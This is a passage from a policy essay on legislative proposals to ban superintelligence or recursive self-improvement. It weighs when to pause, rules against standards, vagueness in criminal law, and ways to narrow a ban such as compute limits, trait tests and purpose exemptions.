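If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year. Waiting is pointless if research barely lowers the risk, and a short wait is enough if research lowers it quickly. Long delays are worthwhile when the risk is high and research lowers it steadily but slowly.

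The model can also produce results that few voters would accept. With a 95% risk and no safety progress, its best option is to launch immediately, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than 40 certain years. When Bostrom values future years 3% less for each year of delay, the best option becomes never launching, even at a 50% risk.

Bostrom's calculations count only people already alive. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said this was not the view he would endorse all things considered. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". That description leaves out an important part of Bostrom's advice, which is to pause after moving quickly towards a system with general intelligence and before releasing it widely.

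Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest when they can test the actual system. In one example, the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. Researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the following year. The best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

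If he is right, a vague ban would slow AI at the wrong stage. He warns that badly designed regulation could delay useful applications "while doing nothing to reduce the real risks". But he chose the rates of progress himself. Anyone who thinks that safety requires decades of basic research, or that no company would stop once it had such a system, has good reason to want the delay earlier.

### A break-even example

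Suppose a year's delay forfeits 1% of everything that people could gain from advanced AI. Call the total value V and the chance of losing all of it p. Going ahead now is worth (1 − p) × V on average. If the extra year reduces the chance of disaster by d, waiting is worth 0.99 × (1 − p + d) × V. Waiting is therefore better when:

d > (1 − p) / 99

If disaster is unlikely, the delay must reduce its chance by about one percentage point to break even. The required reduction is 0.9 points at a 10% risk and 0.5 points at a 50% risk, because the delay does no harm in the cases where everything would have been lost anyway.

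The 1% figure is only an illustration. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay would do more harm than that, because about 2.5% of people alive today would die during the wait. If the risk of disaster were 10%, the delay would have to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay. Suppose civilisation could otherwise last a million years. A one-year delay would then lose a millionth of the value, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one in a million. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI therefore comes from different views about who counts, and better evidence about investors or laboratories would not settle it.

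Someone who is 80 or seriously ill loses more from a year's delay than a healthy 20-year-old does. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. An ageing executive might therefore want to launch sooner than would be good for everyone else, which is a reason not to let companies set the pace.

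### When safety research slows too

The break-even test assumes that safety researchers keep working during the delay. Suppose superintelligence is four years away, the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, and researchers reduce it by two percentage points a year. Superintelligence would then arrive with a risk of 12%. A ban that delayed it by a year without affecting their work would lower the risk to 10%, and that reduction would easily justify losing 1% of the value.

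If the ban slowed safety research by a tenth, researchers would reduce the risk by 1.8 percentage points a year for five years. The risk on arrival would be 11%, so the delay would only just be worthwhile. If it slowed their work by a fifth, the risk would be 12%, the same as without a ban, and everyone would have waited an extra year for no benefit. With a larger slowdown, the risk would be higher than without a ban.

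A slowdown that affects all AI work equally gives safety researchers no advantage. If everyone works 20% more slowly, four years of AI progress takes five, and so does four years of safety research. Legislators, treaty negotiators and others whose work doesn't depend on AI research do gain time. That supports the argument from slow institutions, but only if governments would use the extra year.

A ban could also move people and money into safety research. Bostrom thinks even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might increase safety funding. But the two bills could slow some of this research directly, including the interpretability group's overnight experiments.

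### Would fear slow the right work?

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For AI, Grace suggests moving money away from building large systems that nobody understands and towards understanding them.

A vague ban would probably deter academics more than companies that expect to make a fortune. Grace reports a related objection from Scott Alexander, who feared that criticising AI developers would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to finish first.

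If fear slowed the leading developers by 5% and safety researchers by 20%, then with the same starting figures as before, superintelligence would arrive about two and a half months late, and the risk on arrival would be 13.3% instead of 12%. Protein laboratories and hospitals would also lose useful work, although they were not contributing to the danger.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that frontier companies have more to lose than anyone else. They could forfeit models worth billions, their executives could go to prison, and they cannot easily hide a data centre. They also need huge sums from investors, who can refuse to take the risk. This is a strong argument that severe penalties would deter these companies, but it does not show that vagueness is useful. The US bill's pause would already cover their largest training runs with a numerical limit, and the threat of prison would deter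 an executive at least as well if she knew exactly what was illegal.

A better reply is that harmless customers fund dangerous research. If nervous hospitals and shops stopped buying access to frontier companies' models, the companies would have less to spend on the next model. But this would be a very wasteful way to slow them down. If a company spent a fifth of its revenue on training, customers would have to give up £5 billion of useful services to cut its training budget by £1 billion. A tax on the largest training runs could take the same £1 billion without deterring hospitals and shops from using AI.

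The reply about customers also depends on investors not making up the missing revenue, but they might do so in a race between a few companies. Small developers without such investors would be more likely to close, leaving the frontier companies with fewer competitors.

### What can campaigners promise?

Sanders openly wants a slowdown. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times. Casar, his co-sponsor, has emphasised that the bill would not pause all AI. These positions are consistent if they want to slow the most powerful systems and leave medical tools alone, though a voter might reasonably disagree with that policy.

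Campaigners contradict themselves if they tell voters that the ban won't harm ordinary AI, then tell critics that any such harm is welcome because it gives society more time. If they count slower protein research as a benefit of the ban, they expect the ban to affect that research and should tell voters so. If they sincerely mean to protect ordinary AI, they should regard each abandoned protein project as a loss and support changes that would prevent it.

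Miotti can consistently promise that a ban on superintelligence would spare beneficial AI work, because he thinks a general slowdown does nothing against the threat. For the same reason, if the ban did slow that work, he could not defend the delay as useful. Yudkowsky could, but he could not honestly tell a biologist that her work was safe, because he would give up the exception for biology if it got in the way. Both could support the same bill, and voters would then hear a promise that some of the bill's supporters did not intend to keep.

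Legislators could test whether a campaigner wants to stop only superintelligence or to slow AI in general by offering an amendment that protects protein laboratories without making superintelligence easier to build. A campaigner who wanted to stop only superintelligence would have no reason to refuse it. One who refused because they wanted the ban to keep deterring the laboratories would have to defend a general slowdown openly, including to patients waiting for the laboratories' results.

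## Should a ban be written as a precise rule or a general standard?

Legislators who want to stop superintelligence without deterring beneficial work such as protein research have to decide how much of the law to settle in advance. A rule fixes the limit beforehand, for example at 10^25 operations of training compute, while a standard forbids dangerous AI and leaves a court to decide what counts as dangerous. A ban would probably need some of each, because the few companies close to superintelligence and the thousands of other organizations doing AI work need different things from the law.

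### What each kind of law costs

Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treats the precision of a law as an economic choice. Precise laws deter people more effectively and make trials cheaper. But they cost more to write, prohibit some harmless conduct, allow some harmful conduct, and go out of date sooner.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, compared a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Under the rule, someone decides how fast is too fast before people drive, and under the standard, someone decides afterward. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains that how much detail a law contains is a separate matter. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained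 mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds were rules, but having two made the order more detailed than a single limit would have. People who call a compute limit crude may therefore want a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

A precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard, because officials must decide what is banned before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to apply, because each developer has to pay for advice on what a court would decide, and the court must then decide it. The more often people need to know whether something is banned, the stronger the case for a rule.

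Suppose a precise ban costs £5 million to research and draft, and a vague one costs £1 million. A developer who wants to know whether the ban covers a project pays a lawyer £500 under the precise ban and £5,000 under the vague one. The precise ban becomes cheaper overall once about 890 developers have asked. The vague ban is £3.9 million cheaper if only 20 ask, but the precise one is £41 million cheaper if 10,000 ask.

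The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often people need to know what the law requires, which can be very often even if hardly anyone breaks it. Few companies will ever come near building superintelligence, and their systems may differ enough to need individual scrutiny. But thousands of hospitals, universities and software firms would want to confirm that the ban does not cover them. On Kaplow's analysis, these organisations need a rule, while frontier companies may be able to afford a standard. He also points out that people are more likely to find out what the law requires when doing so is cheap. A small laboratory that can't spend £5,000 on legal advice will guess whether the ban covers its work, and may stop the work as a result.

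Courts can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, because each decision settles a point for later cases. A ban that worked would produce few cases, so developers could not rely on courts to clarify it.

### Compute limits and capability tests

A compute limit is much more predictable than a test of what a system can do, because developers can work out how much computation they will use before they start training. Drafters still have to specify which computation counts toward the limit. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, which a developer might otherwise leave out.

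Under a capability test, a developer may have to build a system to learn whether it was legal to build. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but some other abilities remained hard to predict. The US bill also makes possession an offence, so a developer who ran an honest test and found a forbidden trait would already possess an illegal system. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this problem, though an ability may appear only after someone gives the finished model new tools.

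Harm tests are even harder to apply. The UK draft includes a test of whether a system could make the British armed forces ineffective, which depends on the forces' defences as well as on the system. The developer can't inspect those defences, and an attack might be the only convincing test.

A compute limit will catch some harmless models, although few specialised scientific ones have come near 10^25 operations. ESM3, a large protein model EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about a tenth of that in training. A capability test should in principle catch fewer harmless systems because it targets the danger itself, but many of the abilities it would test for also have good uses. A test of hacking ability, for example, would catch a security firm's tool for finding vulnerabilities, however little compute went into it.

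Compute limits also miss dangerous systems. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10^24 to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, but a limit of 10^25 operations would have covered only GPT-4.

Developers can also improve a model after training it. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) studied techniques such as giving a model tools or better instructions. Most raised test scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

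### Why a fixed compute limit ages

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The table applies that rate to a limit of 10^25 operations set in 2026, and to the university whose hundred chips would need about eight years to reach it.

| Year | Compute needed to match a 10^25 model from 2026 | Time the university would need |
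|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6 weeks |

If legislators left the limit alone, a developer in 2030 could legally build a system as capable as one that would have needed 64 times the limit in 2026. If they lowered it to keep pace, it would soon restrict ordinary university projects, including harmless ones. But the researchers consider halving times from five to 14 months plausible, so the change over two years could be anywhere from about threefold to 28-fold.

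Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how progress could also speed up if AI systems took over AI research. Gains from better model designs, training methods and data don't require new chip factories, so they could come very quickly. A fixed compute limit would then become outdated fastest in the situation that most worries the ban's supporters.

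Cheaper chips cause the opposite error by pushing more ordinary models over a fixed compute threshold. By June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Capability and harm tests need updating less often. If defenders learned to block a certain kind of attack, a system that could carry it out would no longer count as dangerous under a harm test, without any change to the law.

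### The case for a blurred line

Companies can design products to stay just under a numerical limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip reached that limit. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, another chip designed to comply with the limit, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. Nvidia had obeyed the rule, and officials rewrote it in October 2023.

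A developer could get around a compute limit by stopping training just short of it and improving the model afterwards. This would not work against a general standard, because a court could look at how dangerous the finished system was.

American officials had a chance to correct their export rule, but legislators might not get one if a system trained just under a compute limit escaped human control. Supporters of a standard can therefore argue that developers should stay well short of the limit, and that they are more likely to do so if they don't know exactly where it is.

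The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). A regulation required drivers carrying dangerous goods to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A company sent a truck carrying carbon disulphide, a highly flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel, where it exploded and injured about 60 people. The company argued that the regulation was too vague, but the court said it was fair that someone who deliberately went "perilously close" to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line.

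This is a good reason to accept some vagueness for companies training the largest models, which have chosen to work near the danger and can afford lawyers, but not for a hospital. Legislators could also get a safety margin without vagueness by setting a lower numerical limit, although that would cover more organizations whose work is far from the danger.

### How vague can a criminal law be?

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague, because the US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) contains the classic explanation of this doctrine, known as void for vagueness. A law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and it must guide the police and courts well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court added that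 people facing an unclear law near the limits of free speech will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. It still upheld the ordinance Grayned had challenged as vague, a ban on noise that disturbed a school in session, because nobody can expect mathematical certainty from words.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of a sentencing law as too vague. The law required at least 15 years in prison for certain armed offenders with three previous convictions for violent felonies, and the clause extended "violent felony" to any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the earlier crime, rather than look at what the defendant had done, and then decide whether that version was risky enough. The Court had already tried four times to make sense of the clause.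 It stressed that laws about "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when a court applies them to what somebody actually did.

An intent requirement can save a statute that might otherwise be too vague, because it protects people who break the law by accident. In *Boyce*, prosecutors had to prove that the company knowingly broke the regulation, which helped persuade the court that the regulation was fair. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the court also said it would judge business regulation less strictly, partly because companies can be expected to study the law before they act.

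An intent requirement helps less when the unclear word describes a matter of degree. The trucking company could know what it was carrying and whether there was a practical route around the tunnel, but an AI manager could know exactly how much her system sped up research and still not know whether a jury would decide that it "greatly" accelerated the work.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person committed it. The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that people must be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what could make them criminally liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling vitamin C and other products reserved for pharmacies argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court ruled against him, accepting that many laws have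 grey areas at their edges and saying that people running a business can be expected to take special care in judging the risks.

### How the two bills might fare

An American court would probably not strike down the whole US bill. "Greatly accelerate" is a matter of degree, like many phrases courts tolerate, and prosecutors would apply it to a real system. The weakest part is the description of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If prosecutors used it against a trait outside the list of six, a judge would have to imagine a system nobody had built and estimate how the defendant's work might contribute to it, which would be a lot like the exercise the Supreme Court rejected in *Johnson*.

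Judges might avoid the problem by reading the phrase narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a vague law against depriving people of "honest services" by confining it to bribes and kickbacks. The Court could similarly confine the precursor ban to the six listed traits. Such a ruling would help later defendants but come too late for laboratories that had already abandoned their projects.

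The UK bill would be safer still, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret it to fit the European Convention on Human Rights if they can. If they can't, the higher courts may declare it incompatible, but it stays in force. British courts are also used to vague crimes with heavy sentences. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter by gross negligence argued that the offence was too uncertain, because the jury had to decide whether their treatment of a patient was bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, although manslaughter carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

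A developer charged under the UK bill would probably be told that a professional working on automated AI research should have taken legal advice. Detailed regulations from the Home Secretary on the forbidden skills and accelerants would also strengthen the government's case. A law can easily pass these tests and still be too unclear for a university compliance officer to approve a project.

### Designs that combine the two

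The EU's AI Act uses a compute figure as evidence of danger rather than as its definition. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. This is a general standard, and the capabilities needed to meet it rise as the technology advances. But the Act presumes that a model meets the standard once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks.

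The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, using criteria such as its number of business users, and can change the figure as algorithms and chips improve. These powers address the main weaknesses of a fixed limit. A designation could still surprise a small developer, but the developer would learn about its duties from an official decision instead of a criminal trial. Those duties include testing the model, reducing the risks it poses and reporting serious incidents. The Act does not ban a model merely for exceeding the figure.

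A ban could not simply copy this presumption into a criminal offence. American courts do not let a judge tell jurors that they must presume part of a crime unless the defendant disproves it, and European human rights law limits such presumptions. Legislators could instead use the figure to decide who must submit a system for review. The crime would then be going ahead without a review, which is easy to understand. Experts would apply the vaguer test of danger during the review. Developers below the figure would not risk prosecution unless officials had told them to submit a system for review.

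Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier Senate bill is more cautious about updates. According to CongressDocket, it allows a definition other than its compute threshold if the Secretary of Energy proposes one and Congress approves it. Requiring approval protects developers from sudden changes by officials, but a two-year delay in Congress could let the threshold fall behind by a factor of eight, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

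Other proposals start with principles and move to rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends that governments at first require frontier developers to follow broad safety principles under close supervision. Regulators would write more specific rules as they learned which practices worked. This fits Kaplow's analysis, because officials would put off writing rules until they knew enough to write good ones. The approach suits a regulator that talks regularly to a few large companies, but it suits a criminal ban much less well, because the first developers would risk prison while officials were still learning.

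In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They are not certain that the benefits of such a policy would outweigh its drawbacks.

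In November, Casar also suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought some Republicans might support, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would therefore have to specify how much of the research an AI system may do before the work becomes illegal, or name someone who could decide that before a project starts.

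## How could the scope of a ban be narrowed?

Casar's "skinny bill" would narrow a ban by aiming it at one activity. Legislators could instead aim it at large training runs, systems that combine several dangerous traits, certain purposes or a single physical act. Existing laws, treaties and proposals include examples of each approach. These approaches differ in how much useful work they would spare and how easily a determined developer could evade them.

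### A limit on computing power

The most detailed plan for a ban based on computing power came in November 2025 from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The table gives the treaty's main limits, and the last column shows how long training would take on a university's hundred chips. Those chips would need about eight years to reach the US bill's threshold of 10^25 operations.

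| Training compute | Treaty rule | Time on a hundred chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Under 3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24, new model | Approval before training, then monitoring | 3 days to 9½ months |
| Above 10^24, new model | Banned | Over 9½ months |
| Above 10^23, further training of an existing model | Banned | Over 4 weeks |

To get approval, a developer would have to show officials its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing before training began. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The cluster rule would affect few hobbyists, but it would cover the university's hundred chips.

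The treaty's limit for new models is a tenth of the US bill's threshold, but the treaty would give a hospital more freedom to adapt an existing model. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). If a hospital fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own records, it would use about 4 × 10^20 operations, or 4% of the amount that requires approval under the treaty. The US pause would forbid the same work if the model's original training had passed 10^25 operations.

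The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing AI services, and it encourages research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Officials could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above the main limit. Some protein laboratories would need that exemption, because EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with slightly more than 10^24 operations, which is over the limit.

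The limits on research could affect many more people. The treaty restricts new training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training a model across scattered sites. Officials would monitor some of the restricted research and ban the rest. Countries would have to prohibit anyone from assisting the banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it. A lecturer teaching students to train models more efficiently would have to guess what "dramatically" meant, much as an American developer would have to guess what "greatly accelerate" meant.

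The boundary could also move quickly. The Standard reports that under the US bill, the head of the new department would adjust the compute threshold once a year. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits or the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it, but even a 30-day change might disrupt a laboratory in the middle of a nine-month training run.

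Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and could give authoritarian governments tools to abuse. They accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but think the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. They also say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers.

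*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls restricting one research programme "a drop in the bucket" for governments and society. That may be true of society as a whole, but the programme includes the work of many university computer scientists who don't want to build superintelligence.

MIRI wants to restrict research because a compute limit would not last otherwise. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would fit under the treaty's limit in just over two years. The invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. According to the book's website, people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if progress in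 chips and algorithms continues. Governments that want a narrow limit on large data centres to stay effective will therefore be tempted to restrict research too.

### All three traits at once

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a boundary based on a system's properties. He worries most about AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable at the same time. A protein model may be better than any scientist at its task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a contract.

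A ban is much narrower if it covers only systems that have all the listed traits. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI products, of which 300 are general, 200 are highly autonomous and 100 outperform most experts at their tasks. A ban on systems with any one of these traits would cover between 300 and 600 products, while a ban on systems with all three would cover at most 100 and possibly none. The US precursor ban is the broader kind, because it makes a system illegal if it has even one listed trait.

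Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would need approval before training a system with all three traits. The system would be banned outright only if it also exceeded 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations a second in use. His training cap is 1,000 times as high as the one in MIRI's treaty. He also proposes liability rules that reward developers for leaving out at least one trait.

Autonomy is the weak point of the test because customers can add it later. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that gave the model a goal and fed its answers back to it as new instructions. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but it allowed a model that normally just answered questions to do some work on its own. A company could train a general and highly capable model, keep its autonomy low enough to avoid the ban, and leave customers to write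 a program like Auto-GPT.

Legislators could close this gap by covering systems that somebody could easily modify to gain the third trait, much as Sanders and Casar's first summary did for superintelligence. But the ban would then again cover many ordinary chatbots, since most of them are general and a short program can give them some autonomy.

Sobel's proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill also combines three conditions, but they are much harder to test. A developer can measure how long a model works without help, but not whether it could upend international stability. However, a wrong guess would have much less serious consequences than under Sobel's main bill, which carries a possible life sentence. According to ControlAI, the amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort, so a laboratory might lose access to its computers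 for a time.

### One forbidden activity

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X in November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Explaining his skinny bill in an interview released on 11 November, he said he wanted to restrain recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation", according to a transcript linked by Reason. He has not published a text, so the ban's scope depends on what he means by "recursive self-improvement".

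Politicians have described the activity to be banned in several ways. In September, Casar described it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, was narrower still, telling NBC that he meant "AI that can train itself", which he said nobody could yet build (IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*). A law with Khanna's definition would stop nothing that companies do now, but one that used "automate" as loosely as the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate could make current models illegal.

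Khanna also planned his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. Developers would still need to know what counts as self-improvement, because the penalties would apply from the start.

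A ban on research "without human input" would allow automated coding as long as people decided what to build, but it would also allow very fast progress. If people must do a share h of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/h times as fast as before. That limit is twice the old speed if people do half the work, and 100 times if they do a hundredth of it. A company could therefore keep some human input and still get most of the acceleration that the ban's supporters fear.

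Legislators could require people to approve each important step, as ControlAI's draft does, but approval can become a formality. An engineer who approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. To prevent this, the law would need to specify how much review is enough, and both small research groups and large companies would have to meet that standard.

Safety research is the hardest case. The interpretability group's overnight experiments are automated AI research, but the group is studying models rather than building a better one. A short bill could protect the group's work by applying only when an AI system's work goes into training a more capable general model. This protection would be incomplete because a discovery about how models work may also help someone train a stronger one. A company could also describe its ordinary research as interpretability.

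Scher and colleagues would not let companies develop stronger AI in the hope that it would solve the safety problem. They call that plan "an irresponsible gamble", partly because the AI doing the safety research might be impossible to trust. Their objection is much weaker against a group that uses existing models to run its experiments, since that work doesn't require a more capable one.

A law could also require companies to report on recursive self-improvement without banning it. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements. They define recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". "Little" is no clearer than "greatly", but a laboratory that was unsure whether the law applied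 could file a report and carry on working, rather than abandon the project or risk prison. However, a company could report everything truthfully and still build superintelligence.

### Exemptions by purpose

Campaigners often cite chemical weapons as proof that governments can ban a dangerous technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, limits its ban by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

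Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. An ink manufacturer can keep a large supply, but a company that makes no ink would struggle to explain why it had ten tonnes. The convention has stricter rules for a short list of the most dangerous substances, including ricin, but a laboratory can still synthesise up to 100 grams of these chemicals a year for medical or other research without declaring it.

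A purpose test also covers unlisted weapons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list it. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon under the convention because the attackers meant to poison someone with it. Countries added Novichok agents to its lists the following year.

The same approach would protect a model that can do only one thing. An inspector could see from its training data that a protein model was for biology, much as an inspector can see that a factory makes ink. The approach works less well for a general model, because the same model can draft a hospital's discharge letters and write code for an AI laboratory, and no quantity of it would look suspicious. A regulator would have to watch how customers used the model, which would mean reading a lot of private work.

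Developers' intentions are also a poor guide to the danger campaigners fear. A nerve agent usually harms people because somebody wants it to, but superintelligence might kill everyone even if its developers wanted to cure cancer. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They wanted stronger wording for AI because a ban on deliberate design would not stop anyone from creating superintelligence by accident.

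The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. It does not apply to AI developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into use, although tests in real-world conditions can still be covered. These exemptions make sense in a law that mainly regulates products. A university can build and study a model freely, then comply with the Act if it decides to release the model.

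The exemption for work before release would cover almost everything that a ban on developing superintelligence was supposed to stop. The "sole purpose" exemption would be narrower, but the word "sole" could exclude useful work. A university laboratory might lose the exemption by licensing its protein model to a drug company, while a frontier company could qualify by setting up a research division that sold nothing.

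### One forbidden act

In November 2001, the High Court in London ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Parliament responded within three weeks with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

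The Act did not prohibit research cloning. Higher courts later decided that the older embryo law did apply to cloned embryos, so scientists could create them under a licence from the fertility regulator. A team in Newcastle received the first licence in 2004 and hoped to grow stem cells for treating diseases such as diabetes. The researchers could tell without legal advice whether their work involved placing a cloned embryo in a woman, which the Act banned.

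Even this law did not cover an artificial womb, and a doctor could have implanted a cloned embryo in another country. Parliament replaced the Act in 2008 with a rule allowing only certain kinds of embryo to be placed in a woman. But implantation was a good place to draw the line. Nobody could then produce a cloned baby without it, so everything before it could remain legal. It also happens at a definite moment, and the doctor who does it knows she is doing it.

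AI development has no act with all these features. Releasing a model is easy to see, and a ban on unlicensed release would leave laboratories free to experiment. But a company could build superintelligence without releasing anything, by using unreleased models for its own research. MIRI's treaty therefore stops developers before release. Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

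Starting a large training run is a closer match to placing an embryo in a woman. It takes a deliberate decision, vast numbers of chips and a lot of money, and a developer knows when it is about to begin. A law could make it a crime to start one without a licence, which most universities would never need. The law would still have to set the size above which a run needs a licence, so this is a compute limit with a clearer offence. Developers could evade it in the same ways as other compute limits, or divide a large run into several smaller ones. The comparison is also imperfect because a model can become more dangerous by small steps over months, with no equivalent of the clear line between an embryo being in a woman or not.

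### Five projects, five boundaries

The table applies each approach to the five projects from the earlier comparison of the two bills. It assumes that everything past each boundary is banned outright, which is stricter than Aguirre's plan for licences. The banned activity is AI building better AI without human input, and the banned single act is releasing a general-purpose model without a licence. The last row shows the easiest way to keep working towards superintelligence under each ban.

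| Project | Computing power (MIRI's treaty) | All three traits | Activity | Purpose | Single act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University protein-design model | Legal; approval above 10^22, exemption above 10^24 | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Hospital product built on a rented frontier model | Legal with existing models | Unclear if the model is highly autonomous | Legal | Legal | Legal if the supplier has a licence |
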